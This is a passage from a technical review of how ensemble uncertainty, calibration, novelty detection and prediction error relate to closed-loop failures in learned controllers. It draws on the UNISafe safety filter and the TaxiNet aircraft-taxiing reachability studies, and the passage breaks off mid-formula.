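The disagreement grows with the deviation, to about 0.008 at x = 1. A threshold just above the largest disagreement in the expert's recordings would therefore stop the bad ensemble almost at once. But it would also stop the good ensemble whenever a run started at 0.06, because in this example the disagreement measures only the size of x.

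Ensemble members trained from different starting weights disagree only where the data and the training method allow different answers. If all the members learn the same wrong answer, their disagreement is zero. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves that its own ignorance score is zero whenever the members all agree, regardless of the answer or the number of members. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found a shared error of this type in particle physics, where networks too small for their task had a bias that averaging over an ensemble did not remove.

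Separating uncertainty into noise and ignorance can hide systematic prediction errors. *Position* (2025) describes an ensemble whose predictions were systematically wrong on artificial data with almost no noise. Its noise estimate was too high and its ignorance estimate stayed low, so an engineer who monitored only the ignorance estimate would have missed the error.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how far an ensemble's spread can fall below its actual prediction error, using a world model of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's five members share most of their network, which limits how their predictions can differ. For predictions up to 100 steps (two seconds) ahead, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the spread had been the right size.

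Part of the shortfall arose because the software starts every member's next step from the average of all five predictions, so their disagreements can't build up as the errors do. Letting each member continue from its own prediction raised the figure to 33%. The original spread still ranked the predictions well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with error, so it could help a planner choose the more reliable of two predictions. But it greatly understated how wrong both might be. Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no controller, so the effect on closed-loop failures is unknown.

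### Uncertain outputs and their consequences

An uncertainty score for a steering angle covers only that angle, not where the car will end up. For the same unstable machine, controllers with gains of −0.4, −0.7 and −1.0 disagree 30 times as much as the bad ensemble does in the same state. All three are still safe, because at each step they shrink the deviation to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 times its size, respectively. At x = 0.05 they disagree by about 0.012, which is more than the bad ensemble disagrees when it fails.

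Whether a controller fails can also depend on how many errors occur in a row. Sinha and colleagues ask how many consecutive missed detections it takes to make a drone fail. A drone flying at 10 m/s and taking 20 images a second travels half a metre during one missed detection and 10 metres during 20 in a row. A score computed separately for each image can be the same for an isolated miss and for the twentieth in a row, although the drone may have time to recover only from the isolated miss.

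### Several right answers

Suppose a box lies in the middle of a road. In the training recordings, half the drivers steered 10° left to avoid it and half steered 10° right. A generative policy that has learned this well will produce both actions, so its samples will have a standard deviation of 10°. A detector that uses this standard deviation as its uncertainty score will raise a false alarm, because the score is high even though either action would be safe.

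An ordinary ensemble trained on the same recordings can make the opposite error. If its members minimise squared error, they all predict close to the average of the two actions, which is 0°, so the car drives into the box while the ensemble shows almost no disagreement. If the members also estimate noise, their estimate will be about 10°, but an engineer who has set the detector to ignore noise will get no warning from it.

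Measuring the spread separately within the left-hand and right-hand groups would remove the needless alarm, but it would not show whether the policy keeps to one side. A policy that picks left at one step and right at the next can also hit the box, and its samples at any single moment may look exactly like those of a policy that steers safely past.

### Calibration on average

A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong, averaged over a dataset, so that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. If the dataset holds 100 recorded drives of equal length, five of them in fog, a model whose intervals contain the true lane offset in every clear image and in no foggy image still has 95% coverage. Sinha and colleagues point out that training mixes images from many trips and weather conditions, while a car on any one trip will probably meet only one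 kind of weather. On a foggy trip, this model's intervals would miss the true offset in every image, and its errors could keep pushing the car in the same direction.

The controller also influences which states it encounters. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that learns from slow, cautious flights how other aircraft react to it. If it then flies aggressively, the others may react differently, and its predictions can become dangerously wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a planner searching a world model for the best action tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates. The model can therefore be well calibrated on recorded actions and still be badly wrong about the actions the planner selects.

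Recalibration only partly helps. Singh rescaled the robot ensemble's spread separately for each number of steps ahead. This restored the 68% coverage on the released model, but large errors were still more common than the rescaled spread implied. Results were mixed on recordings left out of a model's training.

### Novelty, error and harm

Many detectors flag novel (out-of-distribution) inputs because models tend to make more mistakes on them. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well novelty serves as a proxy for error. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones and ran two image classifiers on all 27 pairs. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one.

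Some of the unfamiliar collections showed only objects that the classifiers had no category for, so every answer was wrong. Even there, the perfect detector's median recall was below 0.93, because it accepted every familiar image, including those the classifiers got wrong. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, recall was lower still, and the detector also rejected many images that the classifiers got right. At one brightness setting, for example, accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points but stayed above 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded mostly correct answers.

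Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, which ranked differently on the novelty test than on the error test. They recommend judging a detector by the errors it catches. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also takes this approach.

A robot's error isn't necessarily harmful either. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose detector might miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar species or a nearby tree. Missing the bird is an error on a novel input, but it is much less likely to cause a collision than missing the tree. Harm can also begin in a familiar state. At x = 0.05, the three controllers with gains near −0.15 are still in a state that the expert visited, but the deviation has already begun to grow.

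### Carrying uncertainty through the dynamics

Engineers can meet some of these objections by calculating how far an uncertain output could move the machine. In a loop with one state variable and errors of up to ε, the deviation is at most ε/(1 − |λ|). If a reliable uncertainty estimate puts the error at no more than 0.1, the deviation can reach 0.2 when λ = 0.5, which is far below the failure limit of 1. When λ = 0.95, the same uncertainty allows a deviation of up to 2, which is twice the failure limit.

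A robot that works from camera images has no simple λ, but it can have a world model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use one to build a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to failure. Their world model compresses the images into a latent state z, a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state z′ for any action. A classifier gives each latent state a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. The filter then learns a value V that satisfies, apart from a discount factor,

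V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }.

V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will have from z onwards if it always takes the safest action. If V(z) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter allows an action if V stays above a small positive number in the next state, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

An ordinary safety filter works only if the world model predicts failures correctly. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car driving into a hazard that was missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter would let it drive on.

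Their method, UNISafe, therefore adds an uncertainty score u for every predicted step. Each network in an ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent state as a bell curve with a mean and width. The score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the curves combined minus the average entropy of the individual curves. The subtraction is meant to remove uncertainty due to noise, leaving only uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If two networks' means differ by 1 cm and each predicts noise of 0.1 cm, the score is 0.69, the maximum for two networks with equal noise. If each predicts noise of 10 cm, the score is about 0.001.

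Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε. For the simulated tasks, the researchers took each held-out recording, found the value that 95% of its uncertainty scores stayed below, and then chose ε so that about 95% of recordings had a value no higher than ε. They then replaced the safety margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. A step that is too uncertain now counts as a failure. V is then also negative in every earlier state from which the robot cannot avoid such a step, so the filter can intervene before the uncertainty itself becomes high.

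The researchers first tested UNISafe on a simulated car, a task simple enough for them to compute which states were truly safe. They trained on 1,000 safe runs and 50 random ones. A filter that used only known failures classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states in which the car faced the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time and the other filter 63%. Over about 10,000 starting states of all kinds, the two filters performed about equally, at 97% for UNISafe and 98% for the other. UNISafe's advantage in classifying states also disappeared when the training data included 500 or more random runs, which showed the world model more of the ways the car could fail.

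In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran an existing controller from 1,000 starting positions with different filters:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
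| Known failures and Jensen–Rényi score (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Ensemble variance gave slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. UNISafe halved the failures and raised the success rate, though it replaced more than a third of the controller's actions. With a diffusion policy in control, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but 28% of runs did not finish.

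Seo and colleagues also used the uncertainty score as a penalty, training a controller whose reward fell as the uncertainty rose. This controller failed in 63% of runs on the block task. When UNISafe checked its actions, the same controller failed in 26%, though a third of the runs did not finish. A large enough reward for an uncertain action can outweigh the penalty, whereas the filter treats the uncertain step as a failure whatever the reward.

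The third task used a real robot arm and a Jenga tower, with 720 recorded runs for training. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. The test didn't measure needless interventions in safe runs, because every replayed sequence had originally led to a collapse.

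UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. In the Jenga tests, the blocks were always in nearly the same arrangement. For inputs that are too unfamiliar, the researchers added a rule that halts the robot if even the safest action has uncertainty above the threshold.

The conformal guarantee covers only the familiar data. It limits how often the filter flags a familiar step as unknown, but not how many dangerous, unfamiliar steps score below the threshold. The whole system has no formal safety guarantee, partly because the filter learns V by trial and error inside an imperfect world model. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even on familiar inputs. The ensemble's members also learn from the same recordings, so they can all predict the same wrong next state, just as the three controllers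 all made the same weak correction.

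## An aircraft taxiing study: computed failure regions compared with error and uncertainty

To judge whether an error or uncertainty score flags the right states, researchers need to know which states lead to failure. Nobody can compute this for most robots, but an aircraft taxiing at constant speed has only three state variables, which makes the computation feasible. Somil Bansal's research group published three papers on this aircraft problem between 2022 and 2024. Chakraborty and Bansal computed the set of states that lead to failure, called the failure region, and Gupta and colleagues used it to train a failure detector. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended both steps to more lighting and weather conditions.

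### The aircraft and its controller

All three papers study TaxiNet, an existing controller that steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan along a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p_x, its distance along the runway, p_y, and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the centreline. The speed v is fixed at 5 m/s, and the control action u is the rate of turn:

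dp_x/dt = v sin θ, dp_y/dt = v cos θ, dθ/dt = u.

A camera on the right wing takes an image, and a convolutional neural network estimates p_x and θ from it. A fixed rule turns the two estimates, written with hats, into a rate of turn:

u = tan(−0.74 p̂_x − 0.44 θ̂).

The expression in brackets is a steering angle in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 m right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7° to the left and turns at about 3.7° a second.

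In Bansal's study, which uses runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, a run fails if the aircraft gets 10 m or more from the centreline. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which also uses TaxiNet, sets the limit at 8 m and counts any heading error above 35° as a failure too, so an aircraft that reaches 9 m from the centreline fails only under the second definition.

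With perfect estimates, this loop is stable, and small deviations fade with a time constant of about 4.5 seconds. A steady error in the position estimate shifts the aircraft's path sideways by the same distance. With a constant 5 m error, an aircraft that starts on the centreline settles 5 m to one side, which is safe. An aircraft that is already 9 m from the centreline and pointing 15° outwards turns back at about 9.9 m if the estimates are perfect, but it leaves the runway in just over a second if the network places it 4 m closer to the centreline than it is. The smaller error causes a failure because it occurs when the aircraft has so little room left.

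### Computing the failure region

Chakraborty and Bansal compute the aircraft's backward reachable tube for a time horizon T with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory. The method starts from a signed distance l(x), which is the aircraft's margin to the edge. For this runway, l(x) = 10 − |p_x|, so the margin is 3 when the aircraft is 3 m inside the edge and −2 when it is 2 m outside. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin the aircraft will have between time t and time T if it is in state x at time t:

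V(x, t) = min over τ from t to T of l(ζ(τ)),

where ζ(τ) is its state at time τ. The aircraft fails if V is zero or negative. An aircraft that is 4 m from the centreline but will later swing out to 12 m has a margin of 6 and a value of −2.

One way to find V is to simulate a run from every state. Reachability analysis avoids this by working backwards from time T, when V equals l. A short step Δt earlier, the smallest margin still to come is either the present margin or the value at the next state x′, whichever is smaller:

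V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) }.

This is almost the rule in the safety filter by Seo and colleagues, except that the action here is TaxiNet's own rather than the safest one available. As Δt shrinks to zero, the rule becomes an equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here f gives the dynamics and π(x) is the controller's action in state x. The first term is the rate at which V changes as the aircraft moves. It is zero while the aircraft's closest approach to the edge (or its furthest point beyond it) is still to come. If that moment is now, V equals l and the second term is zero.

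Solving the equation requires π(x), but there is no known formula for the image the camera would take from each state. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore sampled the controller on a grid with 101 values of each state variable. They rendered an image in X-Plane at each of the roughly one million grid points and ran every image through the network and the steering rule. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a run from every grid point would take 67.5 days, because each run needs a new image at every step.

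Each extra variable multiplies the size of such a grid. The same paper analyses an indoor robot with five state variables, for which the grid had about 24 million points and the computation took 6.5 days.

Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network that outputs V directly, so that they could add time of day and cloud cover to the aircraft's three variables. The network's inputs are the state, the time, the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud cover (clear or overcast). They trained it with DeepReach, which penalises the network wherever its output breaks the variational inequality or differs from l at time T. The neural reachable tube is the set of combinations of state and conditions for which the output is zero or negative. Each of the five runways has its own network, because training one network for all of them was unstable.

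The neural tube is a learned approximation that took about 15 hours to compute, compared with about 19 hours for a grid covering the same five variables. The paper reports that its main findings agree with those from the earlier grid, but it does not report how often simulated runs contradict the tube.

### Failures by day and by night

The computed regions exposed failures that a few random simulations would probably have missed. At a point 110 m along the Grant County runway, Chakraborty and Bansal found an unusually large failure region on the right-hand side. They simulated a morning run from a state in this region and looked at the images. The network had mistaken a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline, so the controller steered towards the strip and off the runway. Finding one such failure by random simulation took 145 runs on average.

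To confirm the cause, they covered the strip in the images with a patch of runway colour, and the aircraft then completed the run. It also completed the run at night without the patch, because the strip was too dark for the network to detect. They then blended the morning strip into the night image from the same state at different strengths. The error in the position estimate fell as the strip got dimmer.

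Darkness also caused failures. Starting near the left edge at 190 m, the aircraft ran off the runway at night because the centreline was barely visible, but it stayed on in the morning. Chakraborty and colleagues found that evening shadows and cloud made little difference. The controller averages neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network, which removes most of the colour change that clouds cause.

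Novelty detectors can misjudge safety in these cases. In the SCOD tests by Sharma and colleagues, the taxiing network was trained only on images from clear mornings, so night images counted as unfamiliar. A perfect novelty detector for that network would flag every night image, including those from the run that was safe only because it was dark, and accept the clear morning images in which the strip misled the network.

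Prediction error and failure also occurred together at the strip. The position error was large when the strip was bright, and both the error and the failure went away when it was dark. More generally, Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the prediction error at 160 m along the runway and described a "striking resemblance" between this map and the failure region. The error was highest where the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centreline, because little of the runway was in view from there. The aircraft also has the least time to recover from these states.

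### Maps of error and uncertainty

Despite this resemblance, the two later papers argue that error and uncertainty are poor indicators of failure. As evidence, they map the starting states for one environment and compare the reachable tube with the states that each score would flag.

Chakraborty and colleagues flag a state if the network's prediction error on the image from that state is above 0.45, then repeat this with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6. They give no units. The flagged states don't match the failure region at any of these thresholds. In one state, the error is above the threshold but the simulated aircraft stays on the runway, so a detector based on error would raise a false alarm. The researchers suggest that the rest of the control system copes with the errors along that path. In another state, the error is below the threshold and the aircraft runs off the runway, so the detector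 would miss the failure.

To measure uncertainty, they trained five versions of the TaxiNet network from different starting weights and flagged states where the variance of the five outputs was above 0.25 or 0.32. In one corner of the map, the ensemble gives no warning because the five networks agree on a wrong estimate, presumably because they learned from the same images. The 2024 paper places this region at the top left, which it elsewhere describes as a corner where the aircraft is near the edge and facing it. Gupta and colleagues had placed it at the top right of their map. Near the middle of the map, the networks disagree although the aircraft is safe. The flagged area also changes a lot between the two thresholds.

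Chakraborty and colleagues report that SCOD, the curvature-based score, did better than the other two methods. They tried thresholds of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. SCOD's labels still differed from the failure region, mostly in the left half of the map.

### How far the comparison goes

The maps show that each kind of mistake occurs in this system, but they don't show how common the mistakes are. Neither paper reports the recall or accuracy of the error, ensemble or SCOD labels, so a reader can't tell whether an error threshold finds 50% of the failing states or 90%. Both papers say that detectors trained on error labels behaved like the labels themselves, but omit those results for brevity. The comparison also covers only one environment.

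The maps can also understate how well prediction error detects failures, because they use only the error in the starting state. Suppose an aircraft starts with a small error, drives for three seconds and then reaches the misleading strip. The map counts the starting state as a missed failure. A detector on a moving aircraft would check the error in every image, so it would raise an alarm at the strip, possibly in time to stop. The papers do not plot the error along the failed run, so it is unclear how many of the missed failures are of this kind.

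The failure region also includes states from which the aircraft would leave the runway even with perfect perception. Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube for an ideal system, in which the network always estimates the state correctly, and found that it is smaller than the real one and lies entirely inside it. In the ideal system, an aircraft 9 m from the centreline and pointing 20° outwards still leaves the runway in about 0.8 seconds, because the control rule can't turn it quickly enough. Its prediction error is zero, so no error threshold could flag it, and an accurate uncertainty estimate would also be low. A fairer test of perception scores would exclude the ideal system's failures and count only those the network adds, but neither of the later papers does this.

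Prediction error still appears to be related to closed-loop failure. Chakraborty and colleagues added images from the failure regions to TaxiNet's training data, labelled them with the correct states and retrained the network. The volume of the failure region fell by 20%, and the average prediction error over 125 random runs at Atlanta, an airport not used for the retraining, fell by 10%. However, the retrained controller was worse than the original in one part of the Atlanta map.

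### A detector trained on the failure region

The reachable tube takes hours to compute and requires a simulator of the runway, so an aircraft can't compute it while taxiing. Gupta and colleagues used it to label training images. They computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of three airports, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two cloud conditions. They rendered images at 20,000 random states for each tube, 240,000 in all, and labeled an image "failure" if its state lay inside the tube. They trained an image classifier, EfficientNet-B0, to predict the label from a single image.

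They tested the classifier at 5 pm, a time of day that was not in the training data, at the three training airports and at two new ones, Newark and San Francisco. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the exercise with labels from neural tubes. They also used conformal calibration to set the alarm threshold so that recall would be at least 99.5% on new images of the same kind as the calibration images. The results under clear skies were:

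| Airport | In training data | 2023 detector: recall / accuracy | 2024 detector, uncalibrated: recall / accuracy | 2024 detector, calibrated: recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 91.5% / 95.9% | 98.8% / 95.3% | 99.5% / 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 97.4% / 98.2% | 99.4% / 97.5% | 99.9% / 94.3% |
| Eielson | Yes | 93.2% / 97.7% | 98.1% / 99.1% | 99.2% / 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 96.3% / 96.3% | 95.3% / 94.9% | 98.1% / 89.0% |
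| San Francisco | No | 90.3% / 89.7% | 99.4% / 84.8% | 99.9% / 72.3% |

Before calibration, the detector raised an alarm when it gave an image at least a 50% chance of belonging to a failing state. Calibration lowered this threshold to about 2%. The detector then caught more failures but also raised more false alarms, most of all at San Francisco. Accuracy there fell from 84.8% to 72.3% under clear skies and from 82.1% to 70.1% under overcast skies. The calibrated detector missed only 0.1% of the failing images, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, and it must have flagged more than a quarter of the safe images.

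The calibration images came from the training airports and included no evening scenes, so the 99.5% guarantee did not strictly apply to these tests. Newark fell short of it, at 98.1%. When the researchers recalibrated with some images from the test conditions, average recall across all airports and both cloud conditions rose from 99.2% to 99.5%. Accuracy at San Francisco dropped further, to 67.0% under clear skies and 64.8% under overcast skies.

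The detector did pick up some of the causes that the researchers had found by hand. It flagged daytime images with misleading runway markings. On some runways it accepted similar images taken at night, when centreline lights helped TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position.

Most of the detector's mistakes were in states near the boundary of the tube, where two nearly identical images can have opposite labels. Some of these mistakes may matter little, because if V changes gradually across the boundary, runs from the nearest states stay on the runway or leave it by only a few centimetres. But if the network locks on to a painted strip from states on only one side of the boundary, V can jump, and a missed alarm there could let the aircraft go far off the runway. The papers don't distinguish these two cases. The detector also did poorly on a test runway with yellow lines, which none of the training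 runways had.

We can't tell from these recall figures whether the detector beats prediction error or uncertainty, because the papers give no matching figures for those methods. The detector also had an advantage unrelated to the choice of score, because it learned from 240,000 images labelled with the outcome that the test measures, while the ensemble and SCOD received no failure labels. Many failing states lie near the edge of the runway, so a simpler rule, such as raising an alarm whenever the network estimates a position more than 8 m from the centreline, might also have caught a large share of them, but neither paper tests such a rule.

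### Slowing the aircraft down

Each time the detector flags an image, the fallback controller reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s while TaxiNet continues to steer. Running the detector slows the whole system from 33 to 25 cycles a second. Gupta and colleagues report that the fallback cut the volume of the failure region from 25.75% to 18.24% in a test at Grant County. Chakraborty and colleagues report a drop from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction, with the 2024 detector and the same fallback rule.

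These percentages are shares of a box of possible states, not failure rates, since an aircraft taxiing normally spends most of its time near the centreline. They also depend on the size of the box. In 2023 the box extended 11 m to either side of the centreline, so about 9% of its volume was already off the runway, where no fallback could help. If the published figures include that part, the fallback removed about 45% of the failing states that were still on the runway, rather than the 29% calculated from the raw figures. The 2024 paper describes a box that extends 15 m to either side. A third of that box is off the runway, which is more than the reported failure region of 25.75%, so that figure can't be a share of the whole box.

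The fallback brakes gently. If all 25 images each second set off an alarm, the aircraft slows by 0.25 m/s each second and takes 20 seconds to stop. The tubes in the 2023 paper cover only 8 seconds, after which the aircraft would still be moving at 3 m/s, so some of the runs that count as rescued may not have reached the edge yet.

Slowing down also helps more in these equations than it might on a real runway. The turn rate u doesn't depend on speed, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the same benchmark with a turn rate of (v/L) tan φ, where φ is the steering angle and L, the distance between the axles, is 5 m. The two models agree at 5 m/s. At lower speeds, the aircraft in the second model turns proportionally more slowly, so it follows the same path as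 at 5 m/s but takes longer to leave the runway, unless it stops first. The speed also depends on how many alarms have already sounded, which makes it a fourth state variable, and neither of Bansal's papers explains how the computed region accounts for it.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that replaces the network's estimates with noisy satellite positioning whenever the detector raises an alarm. The failure region shrank markedly, though they give no percentage. Because the fallback changes only the estimates, this result confirms that perception errors cause many of the failures, even if the size of the error at one moment doesn't reliably identify them.

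### Error bounds that take the dynamics into account

In later work from Bansal's group, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the prediction errors in position and heading stay within fixed bounds. They compute what happens if the errors take the worst allowed values at every moment, rather than checking whether the error in a given state is above a threshold. The variational inequality stays nearly the same, except that the most harmful action an allowed error could cause replaces the controller's single action.

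The study set the bounds from TaxiNet's errors on a set of test images. A coverage of 0.99 means that the bounds include 99% of those errors. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and taxis for 20 seconds, the study proved that no sequence of errors within the bounds can push it off the runway, up to a coverage of 0.9968. At 0.997, the guarantee fails for the original steering rule but holds for a rule with different gains. Two controllers can therefore have the same perception network and error bounds even though only one of them is safe. If the gain on position is too high, the aircraft overcorrects when the network misjudges its position. If the gain on heading is too high, wrong heading estimates can make the controller treat the aircraft as aligned with the centreline while it drifts off the runway.

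The guarantee is conservative, since real errors are unlikely to occur in the worst possible order. It also requires the errors to stay within the bounds throughout the run. The 0.32% of test errors outside the bounds could matter a great deal if they cluster, for instance in every image that shows a painted strip.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* builds a similar bound into the controller. Engineers choose a set of estimation errors that the system must tolerate, and the controller plans so that no error in this set can make the system unsafe. The detector needs to raise an alarm only when the error leaves the set. Enlarging the set reduces alarms but makes the controller more cautious in normal operation. The error threshold is therefore tied directly to failure, unlike the thresholds of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 in the taxiing maps.

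All the taxiing results rest on simulated images and a model with no wind, braking limits or other traffic. Simulation details can affect the results. In Akinwande and colleagues' benchmark, the controller updates the steering angle only once a second, during which the aircraft travels 5 m, whereas Bansal's papers model steering as continuous. Akinwande and colleagues also replace the simulator's camera with a small learned model that generates an image for each state, so that verification software can analyse the whole loop. Their model reproduces X-Plane's runway images more accurately than earlier models did. They note that a safety guarantee computed this way applies to the generated images, with no formal guarantee that these match what a real camera would record.

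## Experiments that change where or how a model errs

The taxiing maps compare failures with the errors TaxiNet happened to make. Researchers can learn more about which errors matter by changing a model's errors on purpose while keeping the rest of the system the same.

### Equal accuracy, unequal control

An early experiment of this kind concerned model-based reinforcement learning, in which a planner chooses actions with a learned world model. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that training the model and planning with it have different goals. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded next states most likely:

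maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a).

The planner searches for the actions with the highest expected reward, but reward does not appear in this formula. Lambert and colleagues called this problem "objective mismatch".

They demonstrated it on cartpole, a standard simulated task in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. They started with a trained network that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of held-out data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Along an expert run, the actions planned with the original and altered networks looked alike except at a peak near step 25.

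Such a search shows that bad models exist among those that fit the data well, but ordinary training might rarely find them. In a second test, Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on data from the whole state space and ran the controller after each pass through the data. For networks that predict a probability distribution, the reward was highest at a very different point in training than the held-out error was lowest. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in newer world models that predict latent states.

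### Errors in the effect of an action

A planner compares actions, so it needs an accurate estimate of how the next state changes with the action. A model's Jacobian is the matrix of rates of change of the predicted next state with respect to the current state and the action. A model can predict recorded data well and still have a badly wrong Jacobian.

Suppose a machine follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the action u never exceeds 0.05 in size in the recordings. Model C predicts x + u + 0.1, so it is always wrong by 0.1. Model D predicts x + 0.4u, so its error on the recordings is at most 0.03. To bring x to zero, a planner using model C applies u = −x − 0.1, and the machine stops 0.1 away from the target. A planner using model D applies u = −2.5x, which gives x(t+1) = −1.5x(t), so the distance from the target grows by half at every step.

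Jackson, Tracy and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition*, trained models to get the Jacobian right. The standard method they started from, EDMD, fits a model to recorded transitions by least squares. Their version, JDMD, minimises

(1 − w) × (prediction error)² + w × (Jacobian error)²,

where w sets the balance and the target Jacobians come from a simplified physics model of the machine. Both kinds of model then served a predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead at every step.

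In one simulated test, a quadrotor had to return to its origin from 50 starting conditions, many of them far away, fast or nearly upside down. It succeeded in 80% of the runs with JDMD and 18% with EDMD. The simplified physics model reached 82% without any learning, so JDMD's advantage over EDMD may come largely from prior knowledge that EDMD didn't have. In successful runs, learning reduced the median tracking error from 0.30 with the physics model to 0.11 with JDMD.

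The evidence about prediction error comes from a different task, in which a small simulated aeroplane pitches up steeply to perch. JDMD learned from 8 recorded runs and EDMD from 24. Over 100 test runs, JDMD's open-loop predictions were worse, with an error of about 1.5 in 74% of the tests, compared with 25% for EDMD. Yet the aeroplane followed its planned path more closely with JDMD, whose Jacobian error was much lower. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the lower Jacobian error explains the better control, but the two models also differed in their training data. They also warn that a physics model whose derivatives have the wrong sign could make the learned model worse.

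*Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026) later found the same reversal on real hardware. A plain neural network predicted recorded motion better than a more structured model, but the drone tracked its targets better overall with the structured model. The paper notes that a small average error does not guarantee the right local sensitivities. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) measured such sensitivities for a simple simulated car. The learned model made the same kind of mistake as Model D. It underestimated the effect of changing the steering, and the shortfall grew as the steering moved further from what the demonstrations contained.

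### Longer training and worse control

Pagadala (2026), in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, changed a model's errors by training it for longer. A controller adjusted the light shining on 64 simulated neurons that fire in response to light. Every 50 milliseconds, it set the brightness to make their average firing rate follow a changing target. It did not know the neurons' sensitivity to light, s, which differed between tests. The model, a small network, predicted the next firing rate from the last four rates, the last four light commands and a candidate command. The controller compared 101 candidates and applied the one with the best predicted result, after penalizing bright light and sudden changes.

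Allowing 10,000 passes through the training data instead of 900 reduced held-out prediction error from 1.61–1.85 Hz to about 1.4 Hz. But on 50 new populations, tracking error rose from 1.31 to 1.89 Hz at s = 1, and from 2.61 to 4.47 Hz at s = 1.4.

Pagadala suspected that the network lacked information about each population's sensitivity. The training data mixed many sensitivities, so the network could reduce its average error while misjudging the effect of light on any one population. To test this, Pagadala gave the network a running estimate of the sensitivity, which a simple formula updated from recent prediction errors. On another 50 populations, at the four highest sensitivities, extending training from 900 to 6,000 passes increased the plain network's tracking error by 1.09 Hz. With the estimate as an extra input, the same extension reduced the error by 1.07 Hz. Pagadala had written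 down the predicted effect before simulating these populations.

The missing estimate clearly mattered, but it does not fully explain why longer training made control worse. In an accurate model, the predicted effect of light rises in step with s. In the plain network, it rose at 39% of the reference rate after long training and at only 9% after short training. The network with long training was better by this measure but still controlled the neurons less well.

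Prediction error was a good guide to tracking error in some conditions. Across 60 stages of training, the correlation between the two was 0.81 at s = 0.6 and −0.08 at s = 1.4. The benefit of the extra input also nearly disappeared when Pagadala made the neurons much noisier. All the tests used one kind of simulated population and a controller that looked only one step ahead.

### Errors in variables that the planner ignores

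Wang and colleagues kept the total error fixed and changed where it occurred. In their simulation, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 moves. Six of the 12 state variables matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random.

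The researchers gave a planner an exact model of the task and added random noise to its predictions, in varying amounts on the relevant and irrelevant variables. They then measured the decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE), which is the average over test runs of

(1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j (ŝ_j(t) − s_j(t))².

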